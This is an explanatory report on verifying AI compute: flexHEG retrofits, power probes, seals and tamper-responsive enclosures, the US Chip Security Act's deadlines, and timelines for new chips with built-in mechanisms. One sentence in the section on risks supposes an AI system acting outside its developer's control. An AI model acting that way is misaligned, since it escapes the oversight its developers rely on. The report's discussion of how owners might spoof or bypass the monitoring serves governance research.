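The most detailed retrofit proposal is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Petrie and Aarne divide it into two parts. A guarantee processor receives data about what the accelerator is doing and checks it against a rule. A secure enclosure around both devices either shows evidence of tampering or responds to it by disabling the accelerator.

The guarantee processor does its checks inside the server and then signs a short certificate stating, for example, that a training run stayed below a limit. An auditor can check the signature without seeing the model, code or data. The processor accepts a later change to the rule only if enough authorised parties have signed it. If the threshold were five out of seven governments, no single government could impose a new rule.

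In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, an arrangement Petrie and Aarne call an interlock. The interlock encrypts outgoing data so that only approved accelerators can read it. This also controls which accelerators can work together. Engineers could treat the accelerator as a black box, so they would need less information from its designer.

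The guarantee processors have to follow data between accelerators, partly to avoid counting the same operations twice. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each processor kept only a running total, B's would report 3,000 operations, and A's would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the pair did only 3,000. Under flexHEG, each processor would keep a separate count for every accelerator that could have influenced its data and send the whole list with each message. For a million accelerators, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators already exchange.

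A developer could still hide earlier training by loading a half-trained model as if it were new data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could require an auditor's approval for outside data or block its use for months. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month wait between runs, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10^27 operations.

### Where a retrofit could go

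Engineers could put a guarantee processor, or a simpler sensor, in several places in an existing server. The third column of this table gives a judgement about a device without an enclosure.

| Retrofit | What it can observe | How easily an owner could detach it | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced network card | Traffic between servers, and GPU memory if the GPU allows it | Fairly easily, but the server needs another card to rejoin the cluster | Card maker and operator, plus the GPU designer for memory access |
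| Replaced management module | Power use and the state of the server | Easily, by putting the old module back | Server maker and operator |
| Device in a spare slot | GPU memory, if the GPU allows it | Very easily, by pulling it out | Operator, and probably the GPU designer |
| Power probe | Patterns in the current that differ between kinds of work | Very easily, by unclipping it | Operator, who has to give inspectors access |
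| Seals and cameras | Whether someone opened or moved the rack | Hard to do unnoticed on many racks | Operator and inspectors |

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outsiders to modify. It already handles the traffic between servers and can encrypt it. Amazon uses its own network cards to keep cloud customers' work separate, which is a commercial precedent for using a network card as a security boundary.

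A network card misses a lot of the data, though. A fast one handles about 100 gigabytes a second, whereas an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink and about 3,000 with its own memory. The 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack can share data over NVLink without any of it reaching a network card. The card could read samples of GPU memory to compensate, but a skilled owner might falsify the samples before they reach it.

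An owner can restore the server's connection by putting an ordinary card back, unless the other servers accept only messages encrypted by flexHEG cards. An owner who controls the whole data centre could swap every card, so the cards still need physical protection. The largest cloud companies also have their own network hardware and management software. Petrie and Aarne think these companies could probably replace both with a flexHEG version, but at considerable cost.

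The management module is easier to change. In many servers it is a plug-in board built to an open standard, so an operator can replace it without replacing the motherboard. The NVL72's module uses the standard's electrical connections but is about 10% smaller, so a flexHEG version may need its own board layout. Operators have less reason to object because the module hardly affects performance, but its readings are easier to falsify.

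Each NVL72 tray also has eight slots for storage drives, and some may be empty. A guarantee processor in one of them could read GPU memory without replacing any existing part. However, Nvidia would have to change its confidential-computing mode to allow this access, and a sophisticated owner could alter the readings as they pass through several other components. A plug-in device is therefore better suited to a developer who wants to prove something to an auditor than to one who wants to avoid control.

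### What a power probe can tell

Training draws current in a different pattern from running a finished model, and an owner can't easily fake the pattern without changing the work or the wiring. Gargiulo and Kulp tested this on one Nvidia H200 (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). They clamped a probe around its power cable and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

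They then disguised training in four ways. A classifier prepared for other disguises caught at least 99% of the training under three of them. Under the fourth, it caught 48–88%, depending on the model, and adding a rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different method on the same type of GPU. The operator declares what work the GPU does, and an inspector records the supply current during that work. Software later raises an alarm if the current looks different, so the inspector needs no examples of forbidden work. The software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

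If every GPU raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, a million GPUs in a large data centre would produce over 110,000 an hour, which is far too many. That rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could look for thousands of GPUs raising alarms together, since frontier training needs that many, but nobody has shown that this works across a cluster.

The method also fails if the first recording is wrong. If the inspector leaves out a permitted kind of work, the software usually raises constant alarms, which at least reveals the mistake. If the operator corrupts the recording, the software can miss hidden training without raising any alarms on permitted work. Kimpson assumes that the operator can't touch the probe. The probe is cheap, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously, which is expensive.

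Both studies used a plug-in GPU with its own power cable. An NVL72 tray takes its power from a bar shared by the whole rack, so engineers would have to find another place to measure each GPU's power.

### Seals, cameras and monitored cables

A seal or camera can show whether someone interfered with a rack, but not what the GPUs computed. Nuclear inspectors already use both, and data centres usually have cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, but says it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous.

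Seals aren't perfect. Petrie and Aarne cite research suggesting that people can defeat some Cold War designs, so they suggest combining several kinds.

Inspectors could also monitor the cables that connect the building to the outside world, without modifying the servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would record a cryptographic fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves. An auditor could later ask for the original data, check it against the fingerprint and have a secure facility rerun the work. The operator would have to store all that data for as long as an agreement required.

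The device would make it hard to get a forbidden model out of the building unnoticed, as long as somebody guards the site against hidden cables and transmitters. It wouldn't stop an operator from training one. It is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

### Keeping an enclosed server cool and working

A tamper-responsive enclosure is harder to build than a seal. Its walls can contain a mesh of fine wires whose electrical properties change when someone drills through the mesh. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. When the sensors detect a breach, the device erases its keys and, if the rule covers future use, destroys the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest burning out critical parts with a stored electric charge, which engineers could add without changing the die.

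Similar enclosures already protect small security processors. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices from IBM and a company called Private Machines held the highest rating under a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM model. It is unclear how well they would resist an attack by a state.

AI accelerators give off much more heat. A Blackwell B200 produces up to 1,200 watts, so 72 of them produce about 86 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the rack. An enclosure between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. One that surrounds the cooler needs openings for air or liquid, which an attacker could also use. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, or keeping the liquid in a closed loop that releases its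 heat at the enclosure's wall.

Repairs may be a bigger problem than heat. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3.1, about one per GPU every nine years, the gap between failures depends on how many GPUs share an enclosure:

| GPUs in one enclosure | Average time between GPU failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 years |
| 4 (one NVL72 tray) | 2¼ years |
| 72 (one NVL72 rack) | 6½ weeks |

Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they need less adapting to each accelerator, but someone would have to open them more often for repairs. The alternative is to include spare GPUs and keep the enclosure shut. If every failure were permanent, about 26 of the 72 GPUs in a rack would have failed after four years, but the real number would be lower because a restart fixes some failures. Spare GPUs would work better in an NVL72, where switches connect all the GPUs, than in Google's systems, where chips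 pass data through their neighbours and one broken chip disrupts the routes.

Inspectors could allow repairs to servers in tamper-evident enclosures and reseal them afterwards. A million GPUs would have about 300 failures a day, so large sites would probably need resident inspectors. They would also need good records, or an owner could disguise tampering as maintenance. *Physical Enclosure Hardening*, an entry in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of computer-security defences, recommends keeping maintenance records and tracking equipment and the people with access to it.

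Warranties could matter more to operators than the price of the parts. A manufacturer might refuse to repair a server after someone else has changed its cooling or fitted an unapproved card. The GPUs in one rack are worth $1.8 million at $25,000 each, so few operators would take that risk voluntarily. A government would probably have to get the manufacturer's approval for the retrofit or agree to cover the losses.

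A tamper response that fires by mistake would be expensive too. If it wrongly destroyed one GPU in a thousand each year, the yearly loss across a million GPUs would be $25 million. Petrie and Aarne guess that operators could bear an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with strong political support.

### Trusting the added parts

A retrofit adds another supply chain to protect. An attacker could replace a guarantee processor on its way to the data centre, or hide a flaw in it at the factory. Governments could inspect randomly chosen processors. They could also fit three from different manufacturers and act only on results that at least two of them produce.

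None of this gives complete certainty. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single inspection method is enough against a highly capable attacker. The Cankaya team's device avoids this problem by using passive optical splitters. These let each side watch the signals directly, so the two sides never have to trust the same processor.

Owners may also have had installed servers for years, and an enclosure can't undo changes an owner made before an inspector sealed the server inside. Inspectors would first have to examine the servers, or at least a random sample, and replace any parts they couldn't check. Enclosures that leave the factory with their sensors running need power in transit. *Memo* (2024), an early outline of flexHEG, suggests batteries or powered shipping, similar to refrigerated transport.

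### Two to four years, if the parts fit

Petrie and Aarne propose a programme costing $10–100 million. It has four projects:

| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Adapt existing tamper-evident methods to AI servers | 2–10 person-years |
| Assess existing processors and design a guarantee processor | 12–44 person-years |
| Record what a group of accelerators computes, and check the record | About 24 person-years |
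| Check those records automatically against a rule | 4 person-years for basic rules, 10 or more extra for complex ones |

Together these come to roughly 40–90 person-years or more. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure could be ready to deploy in one to three years, which overlaps with the CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years.

They estimate that the full system would take two to four years to deploy if it is easy to integrate with current servers. This range covers delivery by firmware as well as by added hardware, because research takes most of the time on both routes. A signed update can reach servers in months, but engineers first have to find a reliable way to record and check work distributed across thousands of accelerators. A firmware version of a simple location check could therefore arrive years before a firmware version of flexHEG.

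If integration is hard, deployment would have to wait until accelerator designers included the system in new products. Designing those products and replacing older chips would take about 4.5 to 6.5 years. Work already done on the retrofit would shorten this only if designers could reuse the guarantee processor.

To find out which case applies, Petrie and Aarne recommend studying how often AI servers need maintenance and exactly when their memory changes during a calculation. Both studies would be cheap compared with the whole programme, so a government unsure about retrofits could sensibly start with them.

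*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives a longer range of three to eight years, or about 2029 to 2033, for wide deployment of tamper-evident retrofits. The slow end seems too pessimistic for a determined effort at large sites, but plausible if chip companies don't help.

### What exists in late 2026

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne set their 2027 goal for flexHEG. They estimated that deployment would take two to four years even if a full programme started immediately, which meant between April 2027 and April 2029. No such programme appears to have started. If one began in late 2026, the same estimate would put deployment between late 2028 and late 2030.

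The early work was promising but small. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues described a proof of concept that used ordinary parts and wasn't intended to meet all their security requirements. It cost less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. *Memo*, from the same month, set a goal of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. A prototype worked in a demonstration that November, and a flexHEG prototype based on detailed power measurements existed by April 2025.

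Progress then slowed. Funding for flexHEG was roughly $4 million, less than half the low end of the proposed budget. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* attributes the lack of active projects in early 2026 to high costs, little prospect of revenue and weak incentives to adopt the technology. Work may have resumed since, but the goals for 2025 and 2027 now look unachievable for the full system. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* is part of a series of project proposals that still includes a call for people to build them.

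Companies are still working on some of the components. TamperSec makes enclosures that it says can go onto existing servers. In a hiring post, jonathan h claims that the enclosures prevent even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, but this is the company's own description. Earendil is developing a device that would instantly and permanently destroy hardware when someone tampers with it. A speaker at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) presented a method of this kind that uses a small detonator inside a modified GPU heatsink. The speaker called the method suitable for immediate deployment, which seems optimistic for a data centre where technicians regularly open servers.

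ZeroRISC, which was founded by the creator of OpenTitan and sells security chips based on it, raised $10 million in June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *ZeroRISC raises $10M to expand open-source silicon security platform* (2025). The chips support secure boot but don't check what an AI accelerator computes.

A power probe with seals and inspections is probably the retrofit closest to practical use, because research on power measurement is active (Gargiulo and Kulp 2026; Kimpson 2026). However, it has only been tested in the laboratory on single GPUs.

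### Fitting a million GPUs

Installation would probably take less time than development. Suppose a government wants to retrofit one million GPUs in racks of 72, or about 13,900 racks. If 50 teams each finish one rack a day, they will need about 278 working days, which is a little over a year at five days a week.

This leaves out the time to manufacture the parts, which depends heavily on the retrofit. Adding one enclosure per rack would require 13,900 enclosures, and adding one management module per tray would require about 250,000 modules. Replacing every network card would require a million cards, because an NVL72 has one for each GPU.

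One rack a day may also be too fast. A rack has 18 trays, so a team working an eight-hour day has less than 27 minutes for each. That could be enough to swap a management module, but probably not to replace four network cards, test the tray and seal it. If each rack took three days, the same 50 teams would need more than two years. To finish as quickly as at one rack a day, the government would have to train 150 teams.

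Downtime would be modest. If each rack is off for one day, 50 teams would take 3,600 GPUs out of service at a time, or 0.36% of the million. The work would be more disruptive to a training run that needs every rack at once, so operators would want to do it between runs.

New servers would keep arriving while the teams worked. If the million GPUs were Blackwells, they would have supplied about 15% of the world's AI computing power in January 2026, and the world total could roughly double during the 278 days of work. Server makers would therefore have to start fitting the same parts at the factory before the teams begin, or new servers without the parts could arrive faster than the teams could retrofit them.

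## Do legal deadlines fit these lead times?

The main US bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, sets a one-year deadline, which is enough time for a software update or a site inspection but not for a new chip. Congress has already spent longer on the bill than it would take to write the software. The bill's later deadline for stronger mechanisms, about four years after enactment, leaves enough time for new hardware only if chip companies start designing it before the government tells them to.

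### From 180 days to a year

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The secretary would have until the end of the first year to assess stronger mechanisms, including workload verification and ways to change how a smuggled chip works. Within another two years, chips would have to carry any of these mechanisms that the secretary found appropriate.

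Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, later rewrote it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. His August 2025 draft (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025) doubled the first deadline to a year. The draft was clearly unfinished, because the report on stronger mechanisms was due a year before the assessment that the report was supposed to summarise.

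His June 2026 version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), keeps the one-year deadline and adds steps before it. Commerce has to start assessing possible mechanisms on the day of enactment, send Congress a report with a roadmap within 210 days and propose a rule within 270.

| | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | Location verification within 1 year | Reliable check for illegal diversion within 1 year |
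| Mechanisms named | None | Site audits, company certifications, timed signals to a trusted server | The same, with stricter conditions on certifications |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years, then yearly for 3 years |
| Stronger requirement | Must follow within 2 years of the assessment | Must follow within 2 years | May follow within 2 years |
| New hardware for location checks | No special limit | Secretary has no duty to require it | Secretary has no duty to require it |

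The June version of the Chip Security Act weakened the requirement as well as lengthening the deadlines. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee approved in March 2026, which required a mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires one only as far as the secretary's report recommends, so a report that recommends little would produce a weak rule. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, but points out that Commerce is free to finish early.

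### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the defence bill with two other measures on chip exports. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to agree, and that the three measures had changed very little.

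The June amendment is a reasonable but uncertain guide to the final deadlines. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but when Scott agreed, it still had to vote on the package, and negotiators had not yet released the final text. Lawmakers were circulating revised language in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

President Trump signed the previous defence act on 18 December 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). If he signs this one on the same day of the year, the deadlines fall as follows:

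| Deadline | Date | What could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days (May 2025 bill) | June 2027 | A location check by software, if most of the code exists |
| 1 year (June 2026 amendment) | December 2027 | Audits, certifications, and software or firmware checks |
| 3 years (May 2025 bill, stronger mechanisms) | December 2029 | A new die, if design starts by December 2027 at the latest |
| 4 years (June 2026 amendment, stronger mechanisms) | December 2030 | A new die, if design starts by December 2028 at the latest |

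The start dates for a new die assume two years of work, the short end of the two-to-three-year range. If the work takes three years, design would have to start a year earlier in each case.

### Meeting the first deadline without new code

A chip company could meet the one-year deadline without changing its chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) supports this reading of the committee's version, listing on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. It estimates that Commerce would need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031, to write rules, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. These tasks don't include inspecting data centres, so the exporters or their customers would presumably have to arrange the audits.

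Companies would have much less than the full year to prepare a software check. They would learn which mechanisms to expect from the secretary's report, due on day 210, which leaves 155 days until the requirement starts. A company that waited for the proposed rule on day 270 would have only 95. That is within the one-to-six-month range for a simple firmware mechanism, but it leaves little time to install the code on customers' machines. Nvidia has a head start with Fleet Intelligence. A competitor without such a tool might begin with audits.

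The accepted mechanisms differ widely in what they can detect. Rehman objects that the audits are only "periodic", so an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at random or at short notice to counter this. Video tours cost less than visits, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could stage one, or even generate the footage with AI. They suggest using timed signals as the first check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

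Certifications need the least new technology. Under the June amendment, a US-headquartered company can confirm that all its chips are accounted for if it keeps continuous, secure control of them, including during repair and disposal. A large American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia could probably qualify with good records. The US could therefore meet its December 2027 deadline in full even if many exported chips carried no new mechanism.

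The requirement also covers only chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Chips already abroad are not covered if they stay with the same owner, although Commerce may check where they are and keep a register of them. The amendment exempts chips in the United States altogether, so it can't be a general check on AI training.

### A second stage that starts too late for a new chip

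The June amendment gives the secretary until December 2028 to decide which stronger mechanisms are worth having, and another two years to require them. A design team that waited for the decision would have to work at the fastest plausible speed to ship chips in large numbers by December 2030. If the design took three years, the chips would arrive a year late.

The report due in mid-2027 could help, because it must identify research that would make the mechanisms harder to defeat. A company that began work then would have almost three and a half years. But it would be spending money on a feature the secretary might never require, because "shall" in the earlier versions has become "may". The company's main reason to go ahead would be commercial. The secretary must also develop incentives for stronger mechanisms and recommend whether chips with them should face looser export controls.

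Tamper-evident hardware might take 18 months to four years, so a project that started on the day of enactment would be ready in time, but one that started after the 2028 assessment might not be ready until late 2032.

A few clauses make new hardware less likely. The amendment says that nothing in it directs the secretary to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the chip. This doesn't appear to forbid either, but a chip designer planning for 2030 would have little reason to expect them. The secretary can also waive the requirements entirely, with 30 days' notice to Congress, after finding, among other things, that they unduly burden US competitiveness.

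### Can chip companies comply?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives said to him privately that of course they could do it. Infobae, which relayed his account, reported that he added that they never put anything in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

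Foster was describing his own conversations, but he also wants the bill to pass. Former congressional staffers remember Nvidia taking the opposite position in 2025. According to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which relays a Semafor report, the company told them that locating chips would take entirely new technology and that the tracking would still be easy to spoof. Both accounts could be true if Nvidia was talking to Foster about a simple timed check and to the staffers about a tracker that could withstand smugglers.

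Nvidia's own statements and plans are better evidence, and they make it hard to argue that the bill's requirements are infeasible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes the company as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia has since built it and plans to make it compulsory for some overseas cloud companies. CBS News reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, which is close to the audits in the bill.

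A group of companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology has also backed the bill in a signed letter, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026, NBC News). These companies know the subject, but they might gain business from a tracking requirement.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University concluded in September 2026 that signals from the chip were the cheapest option, according to MIT Technology Review as relayed by Infobae. This is plausible, because one more timed check costs almost nothing once the software and servers exist, while every inspection takes staff and travel. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* also judged software-only checks relatively cheap.

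How well the checks work at scale and against cheating is still in dispute. Trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, since nobody can validate the technology at that scale without first deploying it. The June amendment allows a compromise by letting Commerce vary the mechanism by region and by company. Commerce could require timed checks in Southeast Asia first and rely on audits elsewhere until it had the results.

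The objection that users could cheat is stronger. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location methods can be brittle and that users can easily spoof some of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that software checks are easier to spoof than tamper-proof hardware and that such hardware needs significant further research. The paper replies that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. A single software bypass that worked on all of them would largely remove that difficulty.

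### Nineteen months in Congress, then a year of rule-making

Almost 19 months passed between the introduction of Cotton's bill and Scott's agreement to include it. With another year for Commerce to write the rule, the first requirement would start about 31 months after the bill was introduced. A new die takes two to three years, so if Nvidia had begun adding a security block to its next design in May 2025, the finished chips could have reached customers at about the same time as a legal requirement for a software check.

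Lobbying caused part of the delay. A former staffer told Semafor that the committee spent six months undoing what Nvidia had told other congressional offices. Progress then came quickly after a scandal in November 2026. Researchers can estimate how long it will take to verify a chip design, but nobody could have predicted when a scandal would speed up legislation.

Rule-making can slip as well. In December 2022, Congress restricted government purchases of semiconductors from certain Chinese manufacturers. Regulators proposed the implementing rule on 17 February 2026, about 38 months later, according to National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips*. The same delay would move the proposed rule under the Chip Security Act from September 2027 to early 2030. The comparison is harsh, because the purchasing ban doesn't take effect until December 2027, so regulators had less reason to hurry.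 Commerce can also act fast. It issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres on 16 November 2026, less than three weeks after the first press report on the matter, though it may have started work before the report.

Chip companies can start engineering work before a law passes. Nvidia built and released its location software while the bill was still in Congress. Political delay matters most for mechanisms that companies have no commercial reason to build, because companies are unlikely to start work on those before they have to.

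### Beijing's questions about backdoors

China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The Chip Security Act had been introduced in the US less than three months earlier, and no law yet required a tracker on any chip. In August, Nvidia responded to both governments by publicly rejecting backdoors and kill switches, because it wanted to reassure Chinese buyers and discourage American lawmakers.

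A timed location check doesn't let anyone read a chip's data or turn the chip off, but foreign buyers may still worry about what later updates will do. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares the bill with the Clipper chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s designed to let the government decode messages. Only one commercial phone used it. The comparison exaggerates what a location check does, but the Clipper chip shows that a security feature can fail because customers don't want it.

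Buyers' consent matters more for an update than for a new chip. A buyer can refuse a mechanism built into a new, faster chip only by going without the chip or buying from another supplier, such as Huawei. The owner of an older chip can refuse an update and keep using the chip, and can refuse again with each new release. A foreign government that objects to the mechanism could order every company in its territory to reject the update.

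The June amendment partly avoids this problem by applying when chips are exported or change hands. A seller can then make the software a condition of delivery. The seller has less power over a customer who stops running the software a year later, beyond refusing to supply more chips. Audits also require the owner to let inspectors in and the local government to allow their visit.

In practice, the consent of countries such as Malaysia and the Gulf states may matter most, because another measure in the same package would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. Some of these countries may have laws that restrict sending data abroad. The amendment directs Commerce to work out how its rules would apply in such places and to be flexible where necessary. Smugglers could look for gaps in any exceptions made to ease acceptance of the mechanism.

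### Foster's licence to operate

In May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Foster planned a bill that would require location checks and stop chips from starting up without a proper licence. The Chip Security Act included only the location tracking. Foster, a former particle physicist who had designed chips, said much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

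According to Infobae, Foster now plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. Petrie's firmware design could add a similar mechanism to new and existing chips in about a year at best. If Foster introduced the bill in January 2027 and it took as long as the Chip Security Act, it would become law in August 2028, and the requirement would start a year later, in August 2029.

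Democrats will control both chambers from January, which could speed up legislation. But licensing is much closer to the kill switch that the Chip Security Act avoids requiring. It also gives owners a stronger reason to refuse an update, because a licence lets someone in another country decide whether their data centre keeps running, while a location check might reveal that they have broken a rule.

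## Would waiting for new chips leave the main risks uncovered?

Waiting for new chips would leave the main risks uncovered if governments did nothing else in the meantime. Even on a fast schedule, chips with a built-in mechanism won't supply most of the world's AI computing power until about 2030, and smugglers are moving chips now. The gap is much larger for some risks than for others. Finding smuggled chips doesn't require new chips, but a state that openly breaks an agreement could probably defeat any mechanism available before the 2030s.

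### The argument and its premises

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* warns that developers could build highly dangerous AI systems before hardened chips are in wide use. Written out in full, the argument against waiting is:

1. A serious risk arises on some date.
2. Chips with a built-in mechanism won't cover enough computing power to control the risk until a later date.
3. Nothing else will control the risk between the two dates.
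4. Therefore, waiting for new chips leaves the risk uncovered during that time.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. But both dates and the meaning of "enough" depend on which risk is being considered.

New chips are still worth pursuing. They take several years to arrive whenever the work begins, so the delay is a reason to start sooner.

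### A calendar from January 2027

Suppose chip companies, researchers and governments all start work in January 2027, with enough money and no long disputes about the rules.

| Route | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Location check by software or firmware | 1–6 months to write, plus installation | During 2027 |
| Licences by firmware | 1 year at best | End of 2027 |
| Tamper-evident enclosures ready to fit | 1–3 years | 2028 to early 2030 |
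| Complete retrofit that checks detailed rules | 2–4 years, if it fits existing servers | 2029 to early 2031 |
| New chips with a built-in mechanism ship in volume | 2–3 years | 2029 to early 2030 |
| Those chips dominate frontier development | 3.7–7.9 years | Late 2030 to late 2034 |
| Tamper-proof hardware ready | 4–8 years | 2031 to early 2035 |

A complete retrofit might be ready no sooner than the first new chips. But it can cover servers that are already installed, whereas new chips have to be installed in large enough numbers to outweigh those servers.

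The start date is optimistic, because *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* expects serious work on stronger hardware to begin only after governments have drafted rules, and adds about a year for the drafting.

### Do the risks come first?

Smuggling is already happening, and someone could hide a large training run today, so neither risk depends on a forecast about AI. Forecasts matter more for estimating how much damage a hidden model could do and when an AI system might act outside its developer's control.

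The forecasts differ widely. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, of the forecasting group AI Futures, gave medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) for an "automated coder", an AI system that could take over all the coding at a leading AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

At the other extreme, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an expert median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its demanding definition requires the AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Combining the two figures gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

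The next table compares these dates with the spread of new chips. It assumes that computing power doubles every 10 months and that every designer switches to the new chips when they first ship in volume, between January 2029 and January 2030.

| Date | Forecast or target | Computing power with a built-in mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | OpenAI's automated researcher | None |
| Mid-2028 | AI Futures' earlier median | None |
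| Mid-2030 | AI Futures' later median | 34–71% |
| 2050 | Expert median for AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Nearly all, except from suppliers that never adopt it |

These dates are for different events, and none is for a catastrophe. A company could automate its coding without having an AI that outperforms most lawyers, and OpenAI's date is its own goal, set when the company benefits from looking ambitious. Still, different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap of about 20 years. A median also means an even chance that the event comes earlier, so a cautious government should prepare for dates before mid-2028 too.

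Waiting for new chips wouldn't necessarily be safe even if the main risks arrived late. Petrie and Aarne point out that AI development after 2030 may run on data centres built before then. How much this matters depends on how fast total computing power grows. If it kept doubling every 10 months, chips installed by the start of 2030 would supply only about 8% of the total three years later. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, they would still supply about 30%.

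Starting too late would do much more harm than starting too early. A retrofit programme might cost $100 million, less than 0.1% of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue. A government that funds one loses little if the 2050 forecast is right, but a government that waits can't make up the lost years if the 2028 dates are right. O'Gara and colleagues similarly conclude from the long lead times that research on these mechanisms can't wait until the risks are obvious.

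### Which mechanisms are still in research?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or product, and "near-term" ones have only engineering work left. Mechanisms rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. "Speculative" mechanisms have no clear route to being built.

Domestic regulators can already use several of the mechanisms, such as cloud companies' records, but treaties are harder to verify. The table lists the six mechanisms that the paper places at the core of treaty verification. The last column gives a separate judgement about whether each one has to wait for a new chip.

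| Mechanism | Rating | Does it need new silicon? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now | No |
| Control of chipmaking equipment and factories | Partly deployable now, the rest near-term | No |
| Metering on the chip | Requires R&D | Yes, for a version that resists tampering well |
| Proof of training | Requires R&D | Probably not |
| flexHEG | Requires R&D | No, if the retrofit works |
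| Hardware off-switch | Requires R&D | Yes |

Proof of training is still immature, but it doesn't require a new chip. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model's weights and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training and checks that the resulting weights match. In one version, firmware on each chip stores fingerprints of the weights, and inspectors check the fingerprints from a sample of chips against the developer's account. The main obstacle is the lack of a protocol that is secure and efficient enough for frontier training. New chips wouldn't remove this obstacle, so waiting for them would gain nothing.

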